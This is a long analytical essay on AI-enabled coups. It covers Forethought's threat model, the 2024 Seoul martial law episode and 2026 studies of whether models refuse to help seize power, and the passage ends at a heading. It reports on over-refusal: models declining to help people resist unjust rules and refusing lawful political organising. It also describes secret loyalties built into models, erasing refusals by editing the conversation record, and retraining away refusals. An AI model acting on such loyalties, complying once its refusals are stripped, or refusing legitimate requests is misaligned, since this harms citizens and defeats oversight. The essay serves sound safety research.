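A race probably has its greatest effect on military adoption of AI. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about autonomous weapons in normal times, but warnings about coups would sound theoretical to a government that feared defeat. A pandemic or a natural disaster could also give a president reason to deploy AI quickly with little oversight.

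Competition between companies in the same country keeps AI capability spread among several owners, but competition between states gives governments a reason to merge those companies. A country that left the race would therefore have one less reason to create a single project, but its chief executives would still control their models and its president would still prefer obedient staff. Forethought doesn't estimate how much of the total risk comes from racing.

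### The proposed safeguards

Forethought wants AI companies to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI. It also says that governments should agree not to use AI to benefit a political party, and that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Companies would write these rules into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, and into their contracts with governments.

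Rules of this kind could make a country safer than it is now. Davidson points out that human soldiers might support a coup against a corrupt and failing government, while engineers might be able to build machines that never would. But it is hard to decide what the machines should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. If they always defer to the court, the judges could stage a coup. If they interpret the law themselves, somebody may find a loophole. The report offers no formula for this and recommends testing an enormous number of unlikely cases in advance.

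Filan pointed out on AXRP that very strict obedience to the law has a drawback too, since the United States began with an illegal separation from Britain. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. He suggested to 80,000 Hours that AI could take more drastic actions only when a wider range of people had authorised them, much as constitutional amendments need large majorities.

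Forethought proposes giving independent auditors access to a model's inner workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it, so they can look for hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's results support giving auditors the training data. The company would also need security against its own executives, with separate teams for different stages of development and several people reviewing every change. A digital fingerprint of the finished model would reveal any later alteration. Davidson has since proposed that laboratories deposit copies of their models with a trusted outside body, so future auditors can examine them with better methods.

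Forethought suggests different rules for different abilities, so that companies can share access without arming criminals. Companies could share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems, and have several public bodies oversee weapons design. The worst arrangement is for a single person to have access. Giving nobody access to a dangerous ability is safer, but only if the company's safeguards hold, because a person who got around them would have sole access.

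Buying from several suppliers works only if the suppliers are independent. Three drone manufacturers offer little protection if they all use one laboratory's AI to design their products. Davidson told AXRP that one company's AI could control a military robot while a competitor's AI had the power to shut it down. The two companies could also audit each other's models, because a secret loyalty in one model is no reason to expect the same loyalty in the other. This is a strong argument for keeping at least two leading laboratories, and Forethought advises against merging them unless other dangers require it.

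An obvious weakness of the safeguards is that the people most likely to attempt a coup are well placed to remove them. The Forethought report replies that a government can't rewrite a contract alone, and that many potential usurpers would act only if they had an easy chance. Davidson adds that a chief executive with no plans for a coup has little reason to object to monitoring now, while there are still thousands of employees to monitor. This seems right for companies, but a president is a harder case. A president who took the warning seriously might put political allies in charge of the laboratories, which would make matters worse.

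### Objections and replies

A successful coup needs public acceptance as well as force. Davidson mentions Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular that it handed power back. He replies that Ghana's officers needed the rest of society to keep working, whereas a ruler with enough AI and robots could replace anyone who refused. That requires automating much of the economy, a far bigger task than automating an army. Until then, a general strike could still bring down a usurper, as it did Kapp in 1920. Davidson accepts that the country would stop functioning if only the army were automated, but he points out that obedient machines would fire on protesters if ordered to.

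The usurper's opponents may also have good AI. When Filan raised this on AXRP, Davidson answered that it would not help them much against a president. Their AI could analyse and recommend, but they would have no legal authority over the army's robots and couldn't install their AI in them. This reply is much weaker if a company attempts the coup. The state would then have the legal authority and very likely access to a competitor's AI, so the company would need a very large lead.

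Filan's other objection is that a would-be ruler has to trust the AI. A model that can hide its loyalty from every auditor might also be hiding other aims from the would-be ruler. Davidson replied that the company could keep some tests out of the model's training and would have reason to trust their results. But he conceded that a plotter would have to deploy the AI in the army faster than a cautious company would, so fear of losing control should discourage some plots. That fear would not stop an overconfident plotter. The coup might succeed, and the AI could later take power from the new ruler.

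Large conspiracies also tend to leak. Davidson's counterexample is Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Many people must have known, yet the fraud continued for years. It ended after outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road, so the case is also a good argument for independent audits. Davidson thinks executives are more likely to drift into a power grab than to plan one from the start, taking slightly more control at each step and finding a good reason every time.

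Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the number "very made up". He assumed that two uncertain steps each had a 40% chance, which gives 16% rather than 10%, then said the total should perhaps be higher because either a company or a president could stage a coup. He had declined to give 80,000 Hours a figure, saying only that he couldn't be confident the risk was below 1%. He told the same interviewer that a takeover probably won't happen, because power is still widely spread and nearly everyone who has some would lose from one.

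## Seoul, December 2024: soldiers' reluctance and what automated forces would remove

Forethought's argument assumes that human staff are a real obstacle to anyone who wants to seize power. South Korea offers the best recent evidence. On 3 December 2024, in a self-coup like Fujimori's in Peru, President Yoon Suk Yeol sent soldiers and police to stop the National Assembly from voting, but it voted anyway. South Korean courts have spent much of the time since working out who obeyed, who refused, and who claimed only afterwards to have refused.

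### The night of 3 December

The opposition controlled the Assembly and was trying to cut Yoon's budget and impeach his officials. At 22:27 Yoon declared martial law on live television. The constitution allows a president to do this in a war or a comparable emergency, but a majority of the Assembly, 151 of its 300 members, can vote to demand an end to it. Yoon therefore had to prevent 151 members from gathering in the chamber to vote.

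His army chief issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, according to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* describes the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, going over a fence. About 280 troops arrived, most of them by helicopter. They carried submachine guns, but Asia Business Daily reported that nobody had issued them live ammunition. Some of the troops broke windows and entered the main building.

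Yoon wanted the soldiers to go further. The Constitutional Court found that he told the special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside", according to the translation in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. He also repeatedly phoned Lee Jin-woo, the general in charge of defending the capital. An officer who overheard the calls testified that Yoon wanted the door broken down, with gunfire if necessary, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. The officer said that in a later call Yoon told Lee to keep trying even if the vote passed, saying he could declare martial law two or three more times.

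At about one in the morning, 190 members voted to end martial law and nobody voted against. The troops began leaving within minutes, and the cabinet lifted the decree at 04:30.

### Who refused, and how

Few people refused outright, and the clearest cases were military lawyers. When the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected that this would violate the constitution (Won, 2025, *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*). One army corps stayed in its barracks after its legal director called the order illegal, while other corps complied.

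Others stalled. Lee asked his subordinates whether they could drag the lawmakers out, and they told him it was hard enough to get in. The Korea Times (2024) reported that only about 40 of his 200 soldiers reached the Assembly grounds and none entered the main building. One counterintelligence officer turned back at a motorway rest stop because he thought his orders were unlawful. A lawmaker told The Korea Times (2024) that the election servers stayed in place because the soldiers sent to take them had in effect refused.

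The best-known delay involved the helicopters, which needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's permission to cross Seoul's airspace. Kim refused three times because the crews wouldn't explain their purpose. Won says this delayed the plotters by 40 minutes. The Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul newspaper, reports that the helicopters waited only about 12 minutes before getting clearance at 23:11. Won puts the first refusal at 22:46, so if clearance came at 23:11, the delay was at most 25 minutes. A lawmaker quoted by Asia Business Daily instead attributes the late arrival to a unit that had neglected its preparations because it assumed the mission would be cancelled.

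These accounts need some caution, because after a failed coup everyone involved has a strong reason to say they resisted it. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said three days later that he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). In September 2026 a Seoul court found that he had played the leading part in sending in the special forces and trying to block the vote. It sentenced him to nine years, the shortest of five commanders' sentences, partly because he had helped investigators from the start. Yeo In-hyung of the Counterintelligence Command got 18 years and Lee got 15, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

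Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case is harder to judge. Cho became a national hero for telling reinforcements not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly, and received a medal in September 2025. Asia News Network's *Court adds extra hearing to impeached South Korean President Yoon's trial* reports his earlier testimony that he was puzzled to see the citizens he was meant to protect trying to stop his men, and that he wanted time to think. One special prosecutor accepted that he had been passive or had in effect refused. A second charged him in August 2026 with taking part in the insurrection, as Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports. Choi (2026), in *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담*, reports the new prosecution team's claim that Cho sent counter-terrorism troops into the grounds and passed on the order to remove lawmakers, even after the vote. His trial has not yet settled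 which version is right. Both could be partly true, since he may have obeyed at first and had doubts later that night.

The evidence for reluctance lower in the chain of command is better, because it comes from judges who were convicting the commanders. *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (Choi, 2026) reports that the court that sentenced Lee noted his soldiers had not used direct force, but attributed this to passive field officers and troops and to resistance from citizens, and refused to accept it as an excuse for Lee. Some field officers did take an active part. In August a court sentenced the colonel who led the special forces' elite 707th unit to 12 years for helping to seal off the Assembly, according to *내란 도모 못하도록 경종 울려야* (Yoon Jun-ho, 2026).

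Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the judges chose this over the death penalty partly because the plan was not very sophisticated and some effort had been made to limit live ammunition and direct force. So the soldiers' restraint was partly due to how their superiors had equipped them. Yoon has appealed, and EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that prosecutors are again seeking the death penalty.

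### Soldiers, lawmakers and the crowd

The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to "citizens' resistance" and the passive way soldiers and police carried out their duties. Kwak Nohyun (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, adds the lawmakers who scaled the walls and the members of Yoon's own party who voted against him. Nobody can test what would have happened without one of these groups, but their roles were different enough to consider separately.

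Only the lawmakers could end martial law legally. If they had stayed at home, there would have been no vote, however reluctant the soldiers were. The crowd made the soldiers' job unpleasant. Without people at the doors, the troops could have occupied the building without hurting anyone, and few of them would have had much reason to refuse orders. The soldiers' reluctance gave the lawmakers time to vote. The troops were armed and trained, and could probably have cleared the chamber if they had been willing to injure a few dozen people.

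The vote then gave the soldiers a lawful reason to stop. Lee says he withdrew his troops after it passed, before Yoon announced the end of martial law.

### Moscow and Beijing

The August 1991 attempt to seize power in Moscow was a coup rather than a self-coup, though it at first looks similar to the events in Seoul. On 18 August a committee that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home. The next day the committee announced that it had taken power, and it sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the republic's parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered around it.

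The KGB's Alpha Group, an elite counter-terrorism unit, prepared to storm the building on the second night. Its officers saw the crowd, expected heavy bloodshed and refused to attack. Army commanders assigned to support the assault also held back, and some had been in contact with Yeltsin's side. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. On 21 August the defence minister withdrew the troops and the coup collapsed.

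Nobody could tell from Alpha's refusal how the army would behave next time. In October 1993 Yeltsin, by then in charge, ordered the army to attack the same building, where parliament was defying him. The generals hesitated for hours before tanks shelled the building.

On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against student protesters. When other units tried to enter two days later, crowds stopped them in the streets. China's leaders removed Xu, who later went to prison, and brought in troops from all over the country. On the night of 3 June they ordered the troops to take Tiananmen Square. Soldiers shot their way through the western suburbs and killed at least hundreds of people. The 38th Army, under other officers, was one of the units that fired.

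A refusal matters a lot when somebody can use the delay it causes. South Korea's lawmakers needed about two and a half hours, and Yeltsin's supporters needed two nights. The protesters in Beijing had more than two weeks, but no institution could use that time to revoke martial law, and the leadership used it to find soldiers who would obey. Xu's stand also depended on him alone, and his superiors could replace him.

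### What the statistics show

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to make soldiers and police defect (change sides or stop obeying), and campaigns that achieved this were much more likely to win. Defections occurred in roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns.

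It is harder to say that defections caused the victories. Soldiers tend to abandon rulers who are already losing, so some defections are a result of success. A deep economic crisis might both drive people into the streets and leave the army unpaid. The data include only campaigns that attracted at least a thousand people, which leaves out movements that the police crushed before they grew that large. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without defections, so a ruler can also fall in other ways, such as through strikes or loss of foreign support.

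The Seoul troops did their job badly, but none of them joined the other side, so they might not count as defectors. A dataset built from public events will miss most behaviour of this kind, so it may understate how much rulers depend on willing soldiers.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which Davidson relies on, explains why soldiers can change their behaviour so quickly. Singh interviewed people who had taken part in Ghana's many coups, and also studied Moscow in 1991. He argues that most officers in a coup care less about who deserves to govern than about avoiding a fight with other soldiers, so each unit tries to join the side it expects the others to join. Plotters seize the radio station to announce a victory they don't yet have, and if enough officers believe them and join, the coup succeeds. This also explains why coups led by top generals succeed more often than mutinies by sergeants,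 since a general can summon other commanders and sound as if the matter is settled.

Moscow's plotters controlled television but used it badly. The evening news showed Yeltsin standing on a tank, and the new acting president's hands shook at a press conference. Yoon's plotters did no better, because the whole country could watch live video of lawmakers climbing into the Assembly and then voting. Singh's theory fits how soon the troops left after the vote. It also makes their conduct a little less admirable, since some may have been waiting to see who would win.

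### What changes when software does the job

The types of refusal seen in Seoul and Moscow would not all disappear in the same way.

| Type of refusal | Example | If software did the job |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Military lawyers object to seizing election servers | Nobody objects unless the developers built in a legal check |
| Delay | A colonel holds up the helicopters | Clearance takes seconds |
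| Half-hearted obedience | Troops avoid using force on lawmakers | The system carries out the order as well as it can |
| Leaks | A commander describes his orders on YouTube | Logs still exist, but the plotter may control them |
| Defection | Tank crews in Moscow go over to Yeltsin | The machines stay put unless someone else gains command of them |

If automated forces replaced soldiers, the biggest loss would probably be half-hearted obedience. This is the easiest way for a person to refuse an order and the hardest to punish, because nobody can prove how fast a soldier should have moved. Engineers treat the same slowness in a machine as a fault and fix it.

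The effect of automation on leaks is less clear. Software can record every order with the time and the name of the person who gave it, which would have made the Korean courts' work much easier. But Kwak spoke out within three days, whereas the public can't see a log until somebody with access decides to publish it.

A usurper gains from automation long before machines have replaced the whole army. Suppose a plan needs 20 officers, and each has a 95% chance of obeying regardless of what the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is about 36%. If software takes over 15 of the jobs, the chance that the remaining five all obey rises to about 77%. Real plans can survive some resistance, as when Colonel Kim delayed the helicopters but couldn't stop them, and real officers influence one another's decisions. Even so, replacing some of the people who might refuse can make a plot much more likely to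 succeed.

Singh's theory suggests that the effect could be even larger, because a small automated force could make the human majority more obedient. If a tenth of an army consists of machines that everyone knows will obey the president, the human officers can guess which side will start with an advantage. They are then more likely to join it, or at least to keep out of the way.

One part of Yoon's scheme hints that an order is more likely to be carried out when it needs fewer people. A court found that he had ordered covert drone flights over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and give himself a reason to declare martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court set his sentence for this at 23 years, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The people who operated the drones could have refused, but the flights went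 ahead, and they surely needed far fewer people than sealing off the Assembly did.

### How far armies had automated by late 2026

Armies were using a lot of AI in 2026, though mostly for tasks other than crowd control. Autonomous drones and ground robots had become important in Ukraine's defence against Russia, and the United States had reportedly used AI to choose targets for its air strikes on Iran (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*). The US military's plan for linking its command systems relied on AI to sort incoming information and speed up decisions. Contractors had also built software that assigns tasks to drones automatically (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

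No army has shown that it could send machines into a parliament building to carry out 190 struggling people. Killing them would be easier to engineer, but the ruler would then face the consequences. For now, the jobs being automated are those of analysts, dispatchers and targeting staff. Such jobs mattered in Seoul, where one of the most useful refusals came from a man who approved flights, and where Yoon's side also needed intelligence officers to locate particular politicians. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon phoned him for help with this, and Hong says he did nothing. Prosecutors have since charged him too. Phone-tracking software could have located the politicians at once.

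Public opinion is unlikely to prevent this kind of automation. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous killing got the least support in every country, and people were consistently more willing to accept uses that don't kill anyone. The survey did not ask about using these systems at home, but tracing phones and clearing flights would be among the uses people accept more readily, as would most of the other staff work that a self-coup needs. The public argument over autonomous weapons, including the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, is mostly about the last stage, killing, although the earlier stages matter just as much when the systems are used at home.

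### The case for machines

Human soldiers are not a reliable protection. Most of the troops in Beijing obeyed orders, and South Korean paratroopers killed well over a hundred people in Gwangju in May 1980, when General Chun Doo-hwan was taking power. Soldiers panic, take revenge and believe what their officers tell them about the people in front of them. A well-designed machine would do none of these things, even after a whole night at a barricade. But a massacre by human troops usually requires someone to choose the right units and keep them away from the news, as China's leaders did. Leaders with obedient machines would not need to do either.

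Machines also need mechanics, fuel, batteries and spare parts, so there would still be people who could refuse. But their refusal would take time to have an effect. A drone that is already charged can fly even if its mechanic refuses to work, and Yoon's attempt was over in six hours. Maintenance crews are therefore a better defence against a long dictatorship than against a quick seizure of power, though they would matter more in a slower attempt like Kapp's.

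The most interesting argument for automation is that it could prevent coups by officers. A general who wants to overthrow a president needs troops who will follow him personally. If the troops are machines that accept orders only from the lawful commander, he can't use them. The United States has done something like this with its nuclear weapons since the 1960s, by fitting electronic locks that a crew can't open without a code from higher up. A country with a long history of military coups could gain a lot from such machines.

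Because Yoon was the lawful commander, the controls that keep a colonel from using the machines would have given him command of them. A machine that obeyed only lawful orders would have had to determine that night whether his decree was lawful, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule formally that it was not. Software could have detected some of the defects, since the prime minister and the responsible ministers had not signed the declaration and nobody had promptly notified the Assembly. But a president who knew that the machines checked signatures would forge them beforehand. Yoon did have a false version of the document made later to hide these defects, which was one of the offences for which the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in July, according to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026).

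A simpler rule might be harder to circumvent. Engineers could forbid military machines to block or enter the legislature unless its speaker has asked for them, regardless of what paperwork the president provides. The rule would be only as secure as the process for changing it, and experiments would be needed to show whether today's AI models follow such rules under pressure.

Old democracies would therefore lose more than they gain from machines that obey only the president. They have had almost no coups by officers for such machines to prevent, and a president is the person most likely to misuse the machines. The balance could be different for Sudan or Thailand.

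South Korea is trying to strengthen the human check. Hwang (2026) reports in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* that the defence ministry is considering a procedure that would let soldiers object to an order of doubtful legality and in some cases refuse it. Current law requires them to obey official orders. Opposition lawmakers fear that such a right would disrupt the chain of command, a reasonable worry in a country that may have to fight North Korea at short notice. The same worry makes automation attractive to armies, and a right to refuse offers no protection if machines have replaced the soldiers who would have used it.

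## Tests of whether AI models refuse to help seize or abuse power

If software takes over the work of soldiers, dispatchers and analysts, its developers could train it to refuse the kinds of orders that people in those jobs have sometimes refused. Two leading AI companies already say they want their models to do something like this. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested how models respond to such orders.

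### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) share Forethought's worry that AI could make human cooperation unnecessary for seizing power. They want Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, calls this encouragement of conscientious objection the document's most striking feature.

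Askell and colleagues leave most cases to the model's judgment. They tell it to ask whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether elections, courts and the press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Their examples of illegitimate conduct include planning a coup, ignoring court rulings, persecuting journalists and building hidden loyalties into AI. They reserve an absolute ban for the most extreme cases, in which the model would be helping a group try to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control".

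The ban applies when the model knows it is taking part in such a scheme or thinks it quite likely, so a model that helps unknowingly hasn't broken the rule. Askell and colleagues also accept that legitimate governments may need to develop dangerously powerful capabilities, including for defence. A state racing to AGI could therefore argue that its project meets such a need.

OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks a set of fixed rules first, then its own adjustable instructions, then those of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. Most of the fixed rules are prohibitions, for instance on breaking the law or causing physical harm. The company also promises not to let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes".

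An OpenAI model is supposed to do nothing when two of its top rules conflict. That is sensible for a chatbot but could be dangerous in an army. Davidson's suggestion that a usurper might win with a tenth of an army's machines assumes that the rest stay idle.

Some legal scholars have proposed basing the limits on AI models on the law instead of on a company's rules. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when their operators order them not to. The agents would otherwise be loyal to their operators. Forethought recommends a similar rule.

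All of this describes what developers want or ought to want. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully match its own document, and Askell and colleagues say much the same about Claude.

### How often models refuse

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests about power. Each request was a single message asking for help in a setting such as a workplace, a market or a government.

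The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense. They refused 14.5% of those in which someone else would lose power and the user would gain none, and 23.6% of power grabs, in which the user would take power from someone else. All 24 models refused the first type least often and power grabs most often. The refusal rate for power grabs rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

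The order is reassuring, but the right rates are hard to determine. People can legitimately take power from one another, for example by winning a promotion that a colleague wanted, and none of the requests mentioned illegal or harmful means, so a model that helped with most of them was not necessarily doing anything wrong. Models would probably refuse open requests for help with a coup more often than these figures suggest.

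Some of the refusals also reflect general caution. The models refused 20.3% of a comparison set of sensitive requests that didn't affect anyone's power, such as dark fiction. Models that refused often in one category also tended to refuse often in the others. But refusals in the comparison set did not rise when a larger group was involved, so the extra reluctance to help take power from a society seems to be about power.

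The user's existing power made surprisingly little difference to whether models refused. Martorell and colleagues described some users as newcomers and others as established or dominant, and found no detectable effect within any single type of request. When they pooled the types, models refused dominant users somewhat more often. Treating users this similarly is a problem in the case of a self-coup, because the person attempting it already holds office.

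Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% for the most compliant model to about 35% for the most cautious. This spread matters more than the average because an official trying to seize power with access to several models needs only one that complies, and can keep rewording the request until it does. Yoon, by contrast, needed many people in Seoul to follow his orders, and each of them could slow him down.

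Martorell and colleagues sent each request only once, so their results don't measure what a persistent user could obtain. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching it on lowered the average refusal rate, so the published rates may be too high for models that reason before they answer.

Models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, and for requests that shifted power, the odds of refusal roughly doubled. This could be useful in a government where AI systems pass instructions to one another, because they would be more likely to refuse an order from another AI than one from a minister. But Martorell and colleagues point out that it also gives an AI agent a reason to pose as a human.

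PowerBench also leaves out pressure from the operator, the organisation that runs the model and can give it standing instructions before any user writes to it. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested the effect of such instructions by measuring how often 17 models gave authoritarian answers to survey questions, imagined dilemmas and ordinary writing tasks. A simple authoritarian instruction from the operator made the answers of 15 models more authoritarian. Expressing authoritarian views is very different from helping to arrest members of parliament, but a ministry that wanted a more pliable model could start with a paragraph of instructions and might not need to retrain it.

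### When the purpose is hidden

In March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five models for *The Dictatorship Eval*, using 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past dictatorships, such as mass surveillance, disinformation and the targeting of critics. In some scenarios, the would-be dictator was a company's management. The requests came at six levels of difficulty, from open demands to tasks whose authoritarian purpose was only implicit.

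Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted all of the open demands, even when the request was spread over several messages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4, from xAI, complied with half of them, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. Grok and DeepSeek both complied more often in longer conversations, where DeepSeek complied with every demand.

At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine changes to programs whose code made their repressive purpose fairly obvious. All five models complied almost every time, and those that had done best on open demands did hardly any better here than the others. Claude Opus 4.6 once declined to improve software for finding and disrupting political dissidents, and another time it did the work but added a warning.

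This result is the most troubling, because most of the work in a repressive state looks like ordinary office work. A minister who wants to track the opposition can ask a programmer or a model for a faster database without explaining the plan. Anthropic's absolute ban offers little protection here, since it does not cover help that a model gives unknowingly.

Human programmers, whom Hall did not test, might not do much better. Plenty of people have kept files and repaired machines for terrible governments without asking what the files and machines were for. But people talk to colleagues and read the news, and may eventually work out what they are part of, which a model given one task at a time has less chance of doing.

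Hall used AI judges to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human raters. Developers have since released newer models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted 96 of Hall's requests to study which political subjects models refuse. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but did not repeat the programming tasks, so it is unclear whether newer models have become better at identifying what a program is for.

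### When somebody insists

In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that 65% of his volunteers obeyed an experimenter who told them to keep giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the strongest available. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 freely downloadable models in the volunteer's place. Each model had 12 buttons for shocks of increasing strength. Whenever it refused to press one, a scripted experimenter insisted, up to five times in a trial.

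The title is more dramatic than the results. In the plainest version of the experiment, three models gave the final shock in 28, 20 and 15 of their 30 trials. Two others did so once each, and the remaining six never did. Overall, the models gave the final shock in about a fifth of the trials, well below Milgram's figure for people. When Pihlakas and Dagohoy say that most models reached or approached the maximum, they are counting each model's single worst trial. One model, Kimi K2.5, never gave the final shock in any version.

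Their variations on the experiment are more informative. When they deleted the model's comments from its record of the conversation and kept only its choices, the share of trials ending in the final shock rose to almost a third. DeepSeek-V3 gave the final shock in 18 of 30 trials, up from none. Inserting false entries that made the model appear to have already pressed earlier buttons raised the overall share by about as much. Threatening to shut the model down made hardly any difference.

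The software discarded some refusals because they were in the wrong format, whereas an officer who refuses an order has refused it whatever the wording. Models were more likely to ignore the required format when they were refusing. After discarding an answer as invalid, the software asked again, and the second time the model might comply.

None of this requires skill at tricking models. Companies that run AI agents trim old messages to save money and retry failed requests automatically, so an operator could erase a refusal by accident. An operator who did it deliberately would control the whole record of the model's inputs and outputs. However, most of the models in this experiment were small, and the strongest commercial models might keep refusing for longer.

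### Refusals that protect the people in power

A model that refuses more requests is not always safer. After a successful self-coup, the usurper makes the rules, so a model that refuses to help people break rules would refuse to help the usurper's opponents.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that did not deserve obedience. Some rules were unjust, absurd or imposed by a body with no right to do so. Others were sound but had been applied unfairly, or the user had a good reason to break them. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords and clubs, and the researchers kept only cases where the problem would be obvious to a moderate, impartial reader. Across 18 set-ups from seven model families, the models refused 75.4% of the requests. They discussed the flaw in the rule in 57.5% of cases but still declined to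 help.

One of the users was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. South Korea's lawmakers were in a similar position when they defied the martial-law decree and voted. A model that treats every decree as binding would have been useless to them. In a coup, such a model can hinder the plotters until they issue their own rules, after which it can hinder everyone else.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer political pattern in refusals. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often four models from Chinese developers and four from American developers refused.

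| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese-developed models** | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| **American-developed models** | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese-developed models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests only to express an opinion (59.7% versus 32.6%). The gap remained when the requests supported the government (53.7% versus 23.6%). Earlier research on Chinese censorship had found the same priority. Censors tolerated a good deal of complaint but removed posts that might lead to collective action of the kind seen outside the Assembly in Seoul.

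Liu and colleagues cannot say whether Chinese regulation caused these refusals, which could also come from the training data or from over-cautious developers. The American-developed models showed a weaker version of both patterns, so the patterns are not unique to China. The models could also distinguish criticism from organising. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of acting on them, the three that answered every time correctly classified political criticism as not mobilisation in 95.2% of cases.

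Whatever their cause, these refusals would help the Chinese government. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show whether a model protects citizens from the state or the reverse, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI refusals will replace the reluctance of soldiers.

### After retraining

All these researchers tested models as developers had released them, but the people most able to seize power with AI could alter the models. Hall says that if the head of a laboratory can alter a model at will, tests of the public version will not reveal the changes. Laboratories also keep the "helpful-only" versions that Davidson worries about, which already lack refusals.

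The published rules don't cover every model. Askell and colleagues wrote Anthropic's constitution for the company's general-access models, and say that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In military work, the limits on a model may depend on the company's contract with the government as well as on the model's training.

It is also unclear who may rewrite the rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi accepts that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic does not say who must approve changes. Thezvi's earlier post, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, points out that in an early 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, whoever sat at the top level could change all the other levels. A critic writing for Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to issue a constitution, and adds that outsiders can see very little of a model's actual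 values.

Anthropic's priorities for Claude limit how far a refusal can go. Claude should refuse to join a power grab even if Anthropic orders it to, but it should not undermine the appropriate people's ability to stop or correct it. Askell and colleagues rank this duty above the model's general ethics because training is unreliable and a model with bad values might otherwise resist correction. That is a good reason, but the ranking means that a refusal lasts only as long as the people who control training want it to. The model could object that a usurper is not an appropriate person to correct it, but a usurper who controlled training could remove that objection too.

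After General Xu refused, Chinese leaders turned to other officers, each of whom might also have refused. Retraining an AI model replaces a whole workforce at once, because every copy of the new model has the same dispositions.

Training a model to refuse still gives some protection, because a usurper has to undo it. That takes time, computing power and, for now, skilled staff who might report what they have been asked to do. It would be a real obstacle to a president acting in a hurry, as Yoon was, but a much smaller one to a laboratory head with months to prepare and an AI that does the research. None of these studies measured how many people and how much work it takes to remove a model's refusals without anyone outside noticing. Those figures would be more useful for judging the danger than another refusal rate.

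### Should a model refuse a lawful official?

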